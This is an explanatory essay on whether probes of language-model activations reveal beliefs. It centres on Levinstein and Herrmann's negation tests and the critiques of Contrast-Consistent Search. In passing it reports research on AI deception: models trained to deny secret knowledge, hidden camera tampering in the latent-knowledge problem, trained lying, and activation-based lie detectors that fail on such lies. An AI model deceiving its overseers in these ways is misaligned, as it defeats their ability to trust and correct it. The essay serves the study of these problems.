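# Levinstein and Herrmann on whether probes reveal language models' beliefs

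## What a probe is, and why one might look for beliefs inside a model

In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that the methods then available for reading a language model's beliefs from its internal activity do not find beliefs. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. As it processes a statement, it computes long lists of numbers. A probe is a small separate program that uses some of those numbers to classify the statement as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe, found that both failed when the statements included negations, and gave reasons to expect problems with other probes of the same general design. They treat whether models have beliefs at all as a separate and largely empirical question.

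### The authors and their papers

Levinstein and Herrmann came to the subject from the theory of rational belief rather than from machine learning. Both work in decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence. Herrmann was at the University of California, Irvine, in 2023 and is now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The University of Illinois, where Levinstein taught, describes Levinstein as a proponent of "accuracy first" epistemology, which treats accuracy as the most basic consideration in judging whether a belief is rational. In March 2026, Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* announced that Levinstein was already on leave at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and would leave the university in the fall to continue at the company.

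Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) first made the argument in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a preprint dated 30 June 2023. A shorter version followed on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper online in 2024 and in print in July 2025, with the order of the argument reversed. In the preprint, Levinstein and Herrmann assume that models have beliefs so that they can test the probes, report that the probes fail, and only then ask whether the assumption was reasonable. In the journal version, they start with whether models have beliefs, reject some arguments that models could not have any, and then turn to the probes. The new order makes it harder to mistake the probes' failure for evidence that models have no beliefs.

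In a second paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) proposed four standards for what a successful probe would have to find: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk (University of Maryland, *Belief and trust in AI*, 2026), Levinstein still held that current methods for interpreting models' internals fail the four standards, on conceptual as well as empirical grounds.

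### From a sentence to a number

Take the sentence "The earth is round". The model first cuts it into tokens, which in English are mostly words, parts of words and punctuation marks: here *The*, *earth*, *is* and *round*. It converts each token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. These lists then pass through a series of computational stages, the layers. LLaMA 30b, the model from Meta on which Levinstein and Herrmann ran their tests, has 60 of them. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, a step known as attention, and then runs each token's list through a small neural network. The list of numbers that a token has at a given layer is its activation at that layer. (Levinstein and Herrmann say "embedding" for the same thing.)

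In models of this type, information flows only forward through the sentence, so the activation for *The* is the same at every layer whether the sentence ends in *round* or *flat*. The activation for *earth* can depend only on *The* and *earth*. Only the activation for *round* can depend on the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore reason that if the model computes and stores a judgement about whether the earth is round, the activation for *round* is the place to look for it.

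The model predicts the next token only from the last token's activation at the final layer, so any information the prediction requires must reach that activation. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the prediction requires representing whether the sentence is true. A probe is a way to find out whether the activation contains such a representation.

The experimenter also has to choose which token's activation to read, and at which layer. The sentences in the 2023 tests ended in a full stop, which is a token too. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both the full stop and the word before it, saw little difference, and settled on the word. They read late layers (the 52nd, 56th and 60th) because they thought a model would probably process grammar and word meaning before truth. That was a plausible guess, but other researchers have chosen differently. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What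 They Say?*, a study from June 2026, reports probe results from layers about two thirds of the way through its two models.

What the probe does with an activation is simple arithmetic. The plainest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

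Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Herrmann and Levinstein explain probing with a toy case in which an activation has two numbers instead of many thousands, which can also illustrate the formula. If the weights are 1 and −0.5 and the constant is 0, an activation of (2, 1) gives a total of 1.5 and an output of about 0.82, which counts as "true", while (−1, 1) gives −1.5 and about 0.18, which counts as "false". The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the activations for true statements lie towards one end of it and those for false statements towards the other, it is a truth direction. More complex probes put several steps of arithmetic between the activation and the output.

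The designers of such probes intend the output as a subjective probability, a measure of how confident the model is that the statement is true. But σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, so an output in that range is no evidence that the probe has found a degree of belief, and that claim needs other support.

A probe's weights come from training, which can be done with or without labels. To train a supervised probe, the experimenter collects statements that people have already marked true or false and runs each one through the language model. The experimenter then adjusts the probe, leaving the language model unchanged, so that the probe's output moves towards 1 for true statements and towards 0 for false ones. Without labels, the experimenter looks for a pattern in the activations that beliefs should show whatever their content. Contrast-Consistent Search, the unsupervised method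 that Levinstein and Herrmann tested, looks for opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. Labels train the probe to match the facts, but only facts that people already know and agree on. Training without labels avoids that limit but doesn't check the probe's output against the facts.

In either case the probe receives only the activation, not the sentence, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are contemplating. The idea has some support, because researchers have used probes and related methods to decode other information from activations, including whether a word is a grammatical subject or a plural, and the state of the board in a model trained on the game Othello. In those cases the experimenter can check the probe's output against a known answer, such as the actual board position, but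 there is no comparable way to look up what a model believes.

A probe's high accuracy does not show that it has found beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports on truth probes that were trained on plain statements and then tested on statements in chat format. The probes ranked a true statement above a false one 92 per cent of the time in one model and 99 per cent in the other, but the paper acknowledges that they may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

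### Why not ask the model, or watch what it does?

Probing is an indirect way to learn what something believes. To learn what people believe, we ask them or watch what they do. Levinstein and Herrmann listed four problems with measuring a model's beliefs, and their list applies to the chatbots and text predictors of 2023.

Levinstein and Herrmann first considered asking a model what it believes. Models often state falsehoods with great conviction, so a model's answer to "Do you believe that the earth is round?" is weak evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted that the question would prompt anything like introspection. The model probably produces an answer that fits its training rather than decoding one of its own activations and reporting the result. Developers also train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which Levinstein and Herrmann say makes the models better at telling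 users what they want to hear.

In the later paper *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but, when asked directly, denied knowing the user's gender. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. The result only partly supports looking inside models, because the most effective way to get the secret out was to write the opening words of a reply and let the model finish it, which requires no access to activations.

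The next problem was that a model gave an observer so little to watch. If someone keeps putting money into an index fund, we conclude that they expect it to rise, even if they never say so. Economists and decision theorists have made this kind of inference exact. One can offer a person a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and the choice reveals which they think likelier. Or one can pay for forecasts by a rule that rewards honesty. Under the Brier score, a person who announces a probability x for some claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. For someone whose real credence, or degree of belief, is p, the expected payment works out as

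1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on the announcement, and it reduces the expected payment least when x equals p. A person who is 70 per cent confident expects to receive 79 cents by announcing 70 per cent and 70 cents by announcing certainty.

None of this obviously carries over to a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot receive the payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. In 2023 a model's behaviour consisted of outputting tokens. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, and the discussion of belief considers how far the complaint about thin evidence still holds.

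A third difficulty is that a model's response can depend on anything in the prompt, and on what the prompt leaves out. If a model agrees that the earth is round, it may have done so because of how the question was worded or what text surrounded it. A cleverer prompt only supplies a different context. Levinstein and Herrmann saw no way to get around this by prompting alone and find out what the model "really thinks". They noted that the study of human judgement has the same problem. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, and some economists have replied that the subjects may have been reasonably picking up hints from what the experimenter did and did not mention.

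Finally, language models produce text much like ours, but they do so very differently, so a model's fluent talk about the round earth is a poor guide to what goes on inside it. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which different bushes are trimmed into identical elephants but still have different twigs and branches underneath.

This last consideration is a reason to distrust the model's outward resemblance to a believer, but it is also a warning to anyone who looks inside, because the numbers there are no easier to interpret than the twigs. The argument for looking inside is that experimenters have such good access. They can inspect every activation and weight, alter one activation and observe how the output changes, and restart the model from exactly the same state as often as necessary. Nobody can do this with a person. Herrmann was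 still describing the same difficulty in March 2026, in the announcement of a public lecture, Bennington College's *Can We Attribute Beliefs and Desires to AIs?* (2026), which says that we can open an AI system but often struggle to make sense of what we find.

### What a working method would be for

A method that worked would let people learn what a model takes to be true in cases they cannot check. AI safety researchers call this aim eliciting latent knowledge, after the title of a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). In their example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The model's predictions may depend on the tampering, even though it never appears on screen. The problem is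 to train the model to report the tampering.

The report contrasts two things that such training might produce. In the summary given by *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a "direct translator" faithfully reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers when the judge is right but diverge when the judge is wrong, which is when the method is needed.

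The same issue arises in more ordinary uses. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that lets a model interview job applicants, recommend whom to hire and give its reasons. The model might rely on race or gender and offer a respectable justification that had nothing to do with the recommendation. A reliable reading of its internal states could expose the mismatch. It could also expose lies, the use alluded to in the title of the 2023 paper, though later results on lie detection are mixed. In *Did you lie*, researchers trained 13 models to lie and found evidence in the models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Lie detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lie, but every detector that relied on activations got much worse when the lie came from training. The paper concludes that existing detectors cannot support confident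 claims about when a model is lying.

A probe trained on labelled statements has to learn from sentences whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The earth is round". Its users then want to apply it to sentences whose truth nobody knows, which works only if what the probe learned carries over to these sentences.

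## Probes trained on labelled statements, and the negation test

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tested whether supervised probes generalize to statements about subjects missing from their training data. They compiled 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. The statements include "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). For each topic, they trained probes on the other five and tested them on that one. A probe that had only learned something about animals or cities would be little help with chemical elements, so success on the missing topic suggested a more general representation of truth.

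Azaria and Mitchell's probe was a small neural network, more complex than a linear probe. It turned an activation into 256 numbers, then 128, then 64, and then one number between 0 and 1. They ran it on activations from five layers of OPT 6.7b, a model from Meta, and it was fairly accurate on topics left out of its training.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a model about five times larger, using layers 52, 56 and 60. They added a seventh set from Azaria and Mitchell, with 10,000 statements about capitals. For each topic and layer they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate, which if anything makes the method look better than it is. Accuracy on the topic left out of training ranged from 69 per cent for elements to 97 per cent for capitals, though many of the statements about capitals overlapped with those about cities. On scientific facts it was 81 to 83 per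 cent.

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then kept the subject matter but negated the statements, which were about science and companies. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They chose negation because, in formal theories of belief, anyone who has a degree of belief in a claim also has one in its negation. Anything that works like a belief should therefore apply to both.

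The negation test had two rounds. In the first, the probes had trained only on affirmative statements about topics other than the one being tested. In the second, the probes tested on negated facts had trained on all seven affirmative sets, including the affirmative facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The probes tested on negated statements about companies had trained on the same seven sets and on negated facts. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

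| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, round 1 | Negated facts, round 2 | Companies | Negated companies, round 1 | Negated companies, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81 | 37 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 60 |
| 56 | 82 | 37 | 57 | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| 60 | 83 | 41 | 53 | 72 | 56 | 57 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The probes scored 37 per cent, which is too low to be explained by guessing. They tended to classify negated statements the wrong way round, and reversing all their classifications would have given 63 per cent accuracy.

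A probe unaffected by the word "not" would make this kind of error, because it would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" and "The earth orbits the sun" the same way. But if "not" had no effect on these probes, they should have scored about 18 per cent on the negated facts, since they scored about 82 per cent on the affirmative ones. Their scores fall between the two, so the negation changed their output, but not enough for them to be as accurate as they were on the affirmative facts.

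The probes' poor performance in the second round is harder to excuse. They had been trained on the label for "The earth orbits the sun" and on hundreds of examples of negation, but still did only a little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not in even slightly different sentences. They accepted that more negated sentences would probably produce a better probe, but they think more data cannot remove their main objection.

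### What the labels leave open

Image classifiers have a well-known version of the problem. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. Adding photographs of cows on sand fixes this. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the equivalent training examples for truth are often unobtainable.

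Most people believe the settled truths that experimenters can label, scientists accept them, and anyone can check them online. "True", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community" may therefore sort the training statements into the same two groups. If they do, the training labels cannot distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks either of the other properties.

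Three probes, one for each of these properties, would all classify "Comets are icy celestial objects that orbit the sun" as true and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" as false. They could disagree about a disputed claim from Levinstein and Herrmann's list, that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour will increase unemployment. If the claim is true, but most people doubt it and economists are divided, the first probe should output a number near 1 and the other two should not. In practice, experimenters have a single probe and don't know which property it tracks. They can't use the disputed claim to find out, because they have no label for it.

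Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the statement that humans have five senses, which appears in many textbooks but is not clearly true. If the statement is labelled "true", a probe that tracks what appears in textbooks will fit the data better than one that tracks the truth.

Some of the properties a probe might track instead of truth are easier to exclude than others. Negated sentences in the training set can exclude "true and contains no negation". Obscure facts and popular misconceptions can exclude "commonly believed", because experts can label them confidently whatever the public thinks. The hardest property to exclude is the one the labellers rely on. If they rely on experts, the labels are wrong whenever the experts are, so no set of statements labelled this way can separate "true" from "accepted by the experts".

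*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested a related rival, "believed in that era". The study paired false statements that a historical figure would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics that the same person would have rejected. For Charles Darwin, one of the accepted falsehoods was that light waves travel through an aether. A probe could tell the two kinds apart with 95 per cent accuracy, so the model's activations contain information about what people once believed. But this probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, and the truth probe gave both kinds of falsehood similarly low scores.

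That is good evidence that the truth probe was not simply detecting claims that somebody once believed. But the experiment does not show whether the probe detects truth or present expert opinion, because we rely on today's physicists to classify claims about the aether as false.

Labels also reflect what people know, which may not be what the model knows. Levinstein and Herrmann thought that choosing statements the model was in a position to know was the easier part of the job. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, think this is harder, because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may have no belief about it.

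To find out what probes do in such cases, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made up places, medicines and words, and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even with an added statistical step that let them leave a statement unclassified. A probe trained on three labels (true, false and neither), which also used the activations of every token in the sentence, did better and carried over better to new topics. But it is still unclear what the third label captures. The experimenters could label a statement "neither" because they had invented the names in it, so the probe could be detecting either an unfamiliar name or the model's lack of a view.

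### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Several replies to the negation result build on work that looked for a truth direction. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), presented evidence that models represent the truth of simple factual statements along such a direction, and that it carries over to other topics and sentence structures. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, in *Truth Is Universal* (2024), asked why probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. They explain the failure using two directions. True statements lie at the same end of the general direction whatever their polarity (affirmative or negated), while true affirmative and true negated statements lie at opposite ends of the polarity-dependent direction.

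A short calculation shows how this can turn a probe's verdicts around. In the simplest version of the account, a statement's activation is roughly

m + t·g + t·s·q

where m is an average activation, g the general direction and q the polarity-dependent one. The number t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In affirmative sentences the difference between true and false lies along g + q, so a simple probe trained on them takes g + q as its weights. In a negated sentence, the part of the activation that depends on truth is t(g − q). The probe's total, measured from its dividing line, is then

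t(g + q) · (g − q) = t(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe classifies negations correctly only when g is longer than q. If q is longer, the total has the wrong sign and the probe classifies true negations as false. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than chance. The relative lengths of these two directions can differ between models and between layers of one model, so the probe's accuracy on negations can differ too.

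In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's, on eight models. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. For Llama-2-7B, the smallest model, the probes succeeded on none of six topics. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for the version of that model trained to follow instructions. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failure in the 2023 experiment to the model. In their view, a simple probe is enough when a model represents truth consistently, and no probe could have found a consistent truth direction in a model that lacked one.

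The trend across models is informative, but Bao and colleagues set a low bar for success. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe 1 and a perfectly inverted one 0. They counted anything above 0.5 as success. In a separate check, they replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, and one of their probes still reached 0.58 on statements about animals, which would count as success even though the model effectively had no training.

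A probe's failure to carry over to negated statements also does not show that the model has no information about them. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined six base models, trained only to predict text, and the assistants built from them. Probes recovered the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, although several of the base models answered poorly about the same statements. The information can lie along a different direction from the one that works for affirmative statements, as the account of Bürger and colleagues allows.

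Even if the fault in 2023 lay with LLaMA 30b, the reply does not affect the argument about labels. A probe that handles negation is not tracking "true and contains no negation", but it may still be tracking "accepted by the scientific community", because adding "not" to a settled claim reverses its acceptance just as it reverses its truth.

### Where in the model to look

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, however, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

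The share of truth-related variation that each direction accounted for changed accordingly. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 per cent and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33 per cent. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal feature of how models represent truth.

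Some readers of *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the LessWrong version of the 2023 paper, commented on which layers to probe. One argued that layers 52 to 60 of 60 were a poor choice because the middle layers process abstract features and the last ones process individual tokens. Another advised training a probe at every layer and using the best layer, which was layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

The objection is right that Levinstein and Herrmann did not report results for the middle layers of LLaMA 30b. It is less clear whether probes on those layers would have handled negation. In the second round, accuracy on negated facts rose from 53 to 57 to 60 per cent with distance from the last layer, but accuracy on negated companies was highest at layer 56. Poulis and colleagues found the inversion in early layers, and their probes still handled negation at layer 25 of 32, so their result doesn't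 explain an inversion near the end of another model.

There is also no single right layer. In the role-playing study, which also used Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain sentences fell to chance on sentences in chat format at layers 24 to 30, close to the layer the commenter recommended, but worked at layer 56. Picking the layer where the probe best fits its training data doesn't solve the problem, because the probes that Poulis and colleagues trained at layer 4 were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but reversed the labels on negated ones. An experimenter needs labelled examples of the new kind of sentence to discover such failures, and there are none for disputed claims.

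### Asking the model to judge

Levinstein and Herrmann had suggested telling the model to "think hard" about a sentence, rather than giving it the sentence alone. If the prompt gave the model more reason to track truth, a probe might be more likely to find the model's representation of truth.

Poulis and colleagues ran something close to this experiment. They put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Some results were encouraging. Without instructions, a probe trained on sums with two operations had transferred only weakly to simple factual statements, but its average AUROC on those statements reached 0.96 with instructions like these. Differently worded instructions also led to similar directions.

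But for simple facts, the direction found with the question was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. Probes trained on bare factual statements got much worse at some layers when the researchers added the question. A truth direction found under one prompt therefore can't be relied on under another. Also, a model that has just read "Answer:" is about to output yes or no, so the probe may be detecting the coming answer rather than a judgement that the model makes whenever it reads the sentence.

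The question did not help with harder statements. Poulis and colleagues gave the model claims such as that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57 on the five-city version, although a probe trained directly on five cities reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. For the sums, the model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the line, in which case there is no judgement for a probe to find. That cannot fully explain the result for the cities, where the activations did contain usable information, but not along the direction the probe had learned from the easier task. All four models in the study were small (2 to 9 billion parameters), and larger ones may manage longer calculations.

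### From false statements to lies

Lie detection adds another property that can coincide with truth. When a model has been told to answer honestly, the true answer is also the answer that the task calls for. A probe trained only on such cases could have learned either property, as Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. When the task calls for a lie, the two answers differ, and a probe that follows the called-for answer will score below chance as a detector of truth. In Jayabahu's experiments, which used a simple game in which the prompt states the true answer, a probe trained on both honest and deceptive cases could still recover that answer, so the below-chance score did not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

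That remedy requires labelled examples of the deception in question. Researchers can easily produce them by telling a model to lie, but producing them is much harder when the lying is an unintended result of training. The activation-based detectors in the UK AI Security Institute's *Did you lie* were also much worse at catching lies that came from training.

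## Contrast-Consistent Search: looking for truth through coherence alone

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested. Burns, Ye and colleagues expected a model's representation of truth to take opposite values for a statement and its negation, and few other features of the activations to do so. If they were right, researchers could train a probe on disputed claims as well as settled ones.

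### Contrast pairs and two losses

A contrast pair consists of an affirmative text, x+, and its negation, x−. The pair can be "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", or a question followed by each possible answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The experimenter feeds the two texts to the model separately and takes the last token's activation from each.

The two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, Burns and colleagues normalized the activations by subtracting the average affirmative activation from every affirmative one and the average negated activation from every negated one, so that both groups averaged zero. In practice they also rescaled the groups to have the same spread.

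Call the probe's outputs for the two activations p(x+) and p(x−). Training minimizes the sum of two penalties, or losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (1 − p(x+) − p(x−))²

confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency loss is zero when the probe's outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as probabilities should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also have zero consistency loss. The confidence loss, which is the square of the smaller output, penalizes such a probe.

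| p(x+) and p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Levinstein and Herrmann use the second and third rows to show that the outputs are not credences. Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident in a statement. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 reduce the loss to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, whatever the model's credence. The Brier score would reward an output of 0.6 for matching the model's credence, but calculating it requires knowing which statement is true. At best, CCS reveals which statement in a pair the model accepts, not how confident the model is.

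The losses don't measure accuracy either. A probe that outputs 0.99 for every affirmative sentence and 0.01 for every sentence containing "not" also has a loss of 0.0001. If half the affirmative sentences are true, the probe is right half the time.

The losses also don't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50 per cent. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting models' factual errors, still includes CCS and uses labels only to decide which end means "true".

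### From the first results to LLaMA 30b

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy on the other five. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, were 67.2 per cent accurate, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent.

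CCS often scored above 80 per cent on individual datasets. A version trained on all ten datasets together averaged 84.8 per cent on UnifiedQA but only 62.1 per cent on GPT-J. GPT-J was the only one of the six models in which information flows strictly forward through the text, as it does in LLaMA.

One experiment came close to testing whether CCS could work as a lie detector. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. But putting correctly answered questions first affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers.

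Levinstein and Herrmann then tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, pairing the statements about science and companies with their negations. The probes achieved low losses, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent. The table shows the results for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units, which makes them nonlinear.

| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy (per cent) | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
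|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes had learned to detect "not". The preprint gave this as the usual explanation for the low losses. Levinstein and Herrmann corrected that explanation in the journal version, crediting Daniel Filan with pointing out that linear probes could not have separated the two groups after normalization.

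A linear probe adds up weighted numbers, so if two groups of activations have the same average, the probe's outputs for them do too. The probe therefore can't put every affirmative sentence above its dividing line and every negated one below it. A nonlinear probe can do this. Suppose the affirmative activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negated ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The groups have the same average and the same spread, but a probe that checks whether the two numbers have the same sign separates them perfectly.

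The linear probes still failed. They found other low-loss directions unrelated to truth, and their accuracy was 53 to 56 per cent. The correction changes what the probes had learned but doesn't make them more accurate.

However, CCS does not fail on every model of this kind. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran it on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, halfway through the model. It was 99 per cent accurate on statements about cities but stayed close to chance on two harder datasets. Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of late layers may have contributed to their result, but their main objection to CCS does not depend on that result.

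### Can coherence single out truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe can satisfy the rules of probability while tracking something other than truth. Take any property P that a sentence can have, such as being commonly believed. For any sentence x,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

"True and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" are exact opposites, so their probabilities add up to 1, just as those of "true" and "false" do. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that coherence cannot distinguish truth from truth combined with some other property.

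The identity is correct, but it applies "true and commonly believed" and the opposite property to the same sentence, while CCS applies one rule to two sentences, x and not-x. Suppose x is a truth that most people reject. The rule "true and commonly believed" gives 0 for x, because x is not commonly believed, and 0 for not-x, which is commonly believed but false. The outputs add up to 0 instead of 1, so the pair has a loss of 1. "True or commonly believed", another of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, gives 1 for both sentences and has an even higher loss.

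Such a rule can have a low loss if the dataset contains few unpopular truths. If one pair in a hundred contained an unpopular truth and the rest had no loss, the average loss would be 0.01, about the same as that of the LLaMA 30b probes at layers 52 and 60. But an experimenter could expose the rule by adding more unpopular truths, without labeling them.

No such remedy works against "true according to person X". If X has an opinion on every pair and never accepts both sides, the rule gives 1 to one sentence and 0 to the other, however wrong X is. Testing more of the rules of probability, such as those for sentences joined by "and", would exclude people whose opinions conflict, but not someone whose mistakes are consistent with one another. A complete description of a world in which Paris is in Italy can be as coherent as a description of ours. Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion therefore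 still holds, although the identity they use doesn't establish it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a version that does fit CCS. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, a probe can output 1 for x+ and 0 for x− when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both losses are zero. The feature can be "true and commonly believed", because this probe applies the opposite rule to the negated text, as the identity requires.

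Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem extends the result to probes with less extreme outputs, using a corrected loss that treats high and low outputs alike. Replacing both outputs with 1 minus their value wherever a probe's verdict differs from the one wanted doesn't change this loss, so any set of verdicts can be produced at the same loss as the original. They acknowledge that their proofs show only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can compute their outputs from the activations or that training will find them.

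### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the probes do learn. Using film reviews and Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, they trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, they randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free probes' accuracy at predicting whether a review was positive fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word with 100 per cent accuracy.

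Few real datasets contain anything so odd, so the next experiment added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that the label-free probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion.

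That explanation does not cover another experiment, in which the prompt did not include Alice's answer to the final question. Alice sorted texts by topic and, because she disliked capitalism, always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting points.

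Burns and colleagues found that a simpler method with no test of consistency was almost as accurate as CCS, averaging 70.1 per cent. It takes the differences between the paired activations and finds the direction along which they vary most. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on the statements about cities, the confidence loss alone gave 98 per cent accuracy and the consistency loss alone gave 70 per cent. They found that the confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. So CCS tends to find the most prominent difference that remains within the pairs, and it succeeds when that difference is truth.

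One of the harder datasets, for example, asks which of two events is more likely to be the cause or effect of a third. The two options often differ in pleasantness as well as correctness. Schouten and Bloem developed a variant of CCS that ranks several consistent directions. The first direction tracked pleasantness, and the second picked the correct answer 70 per cent of the time.

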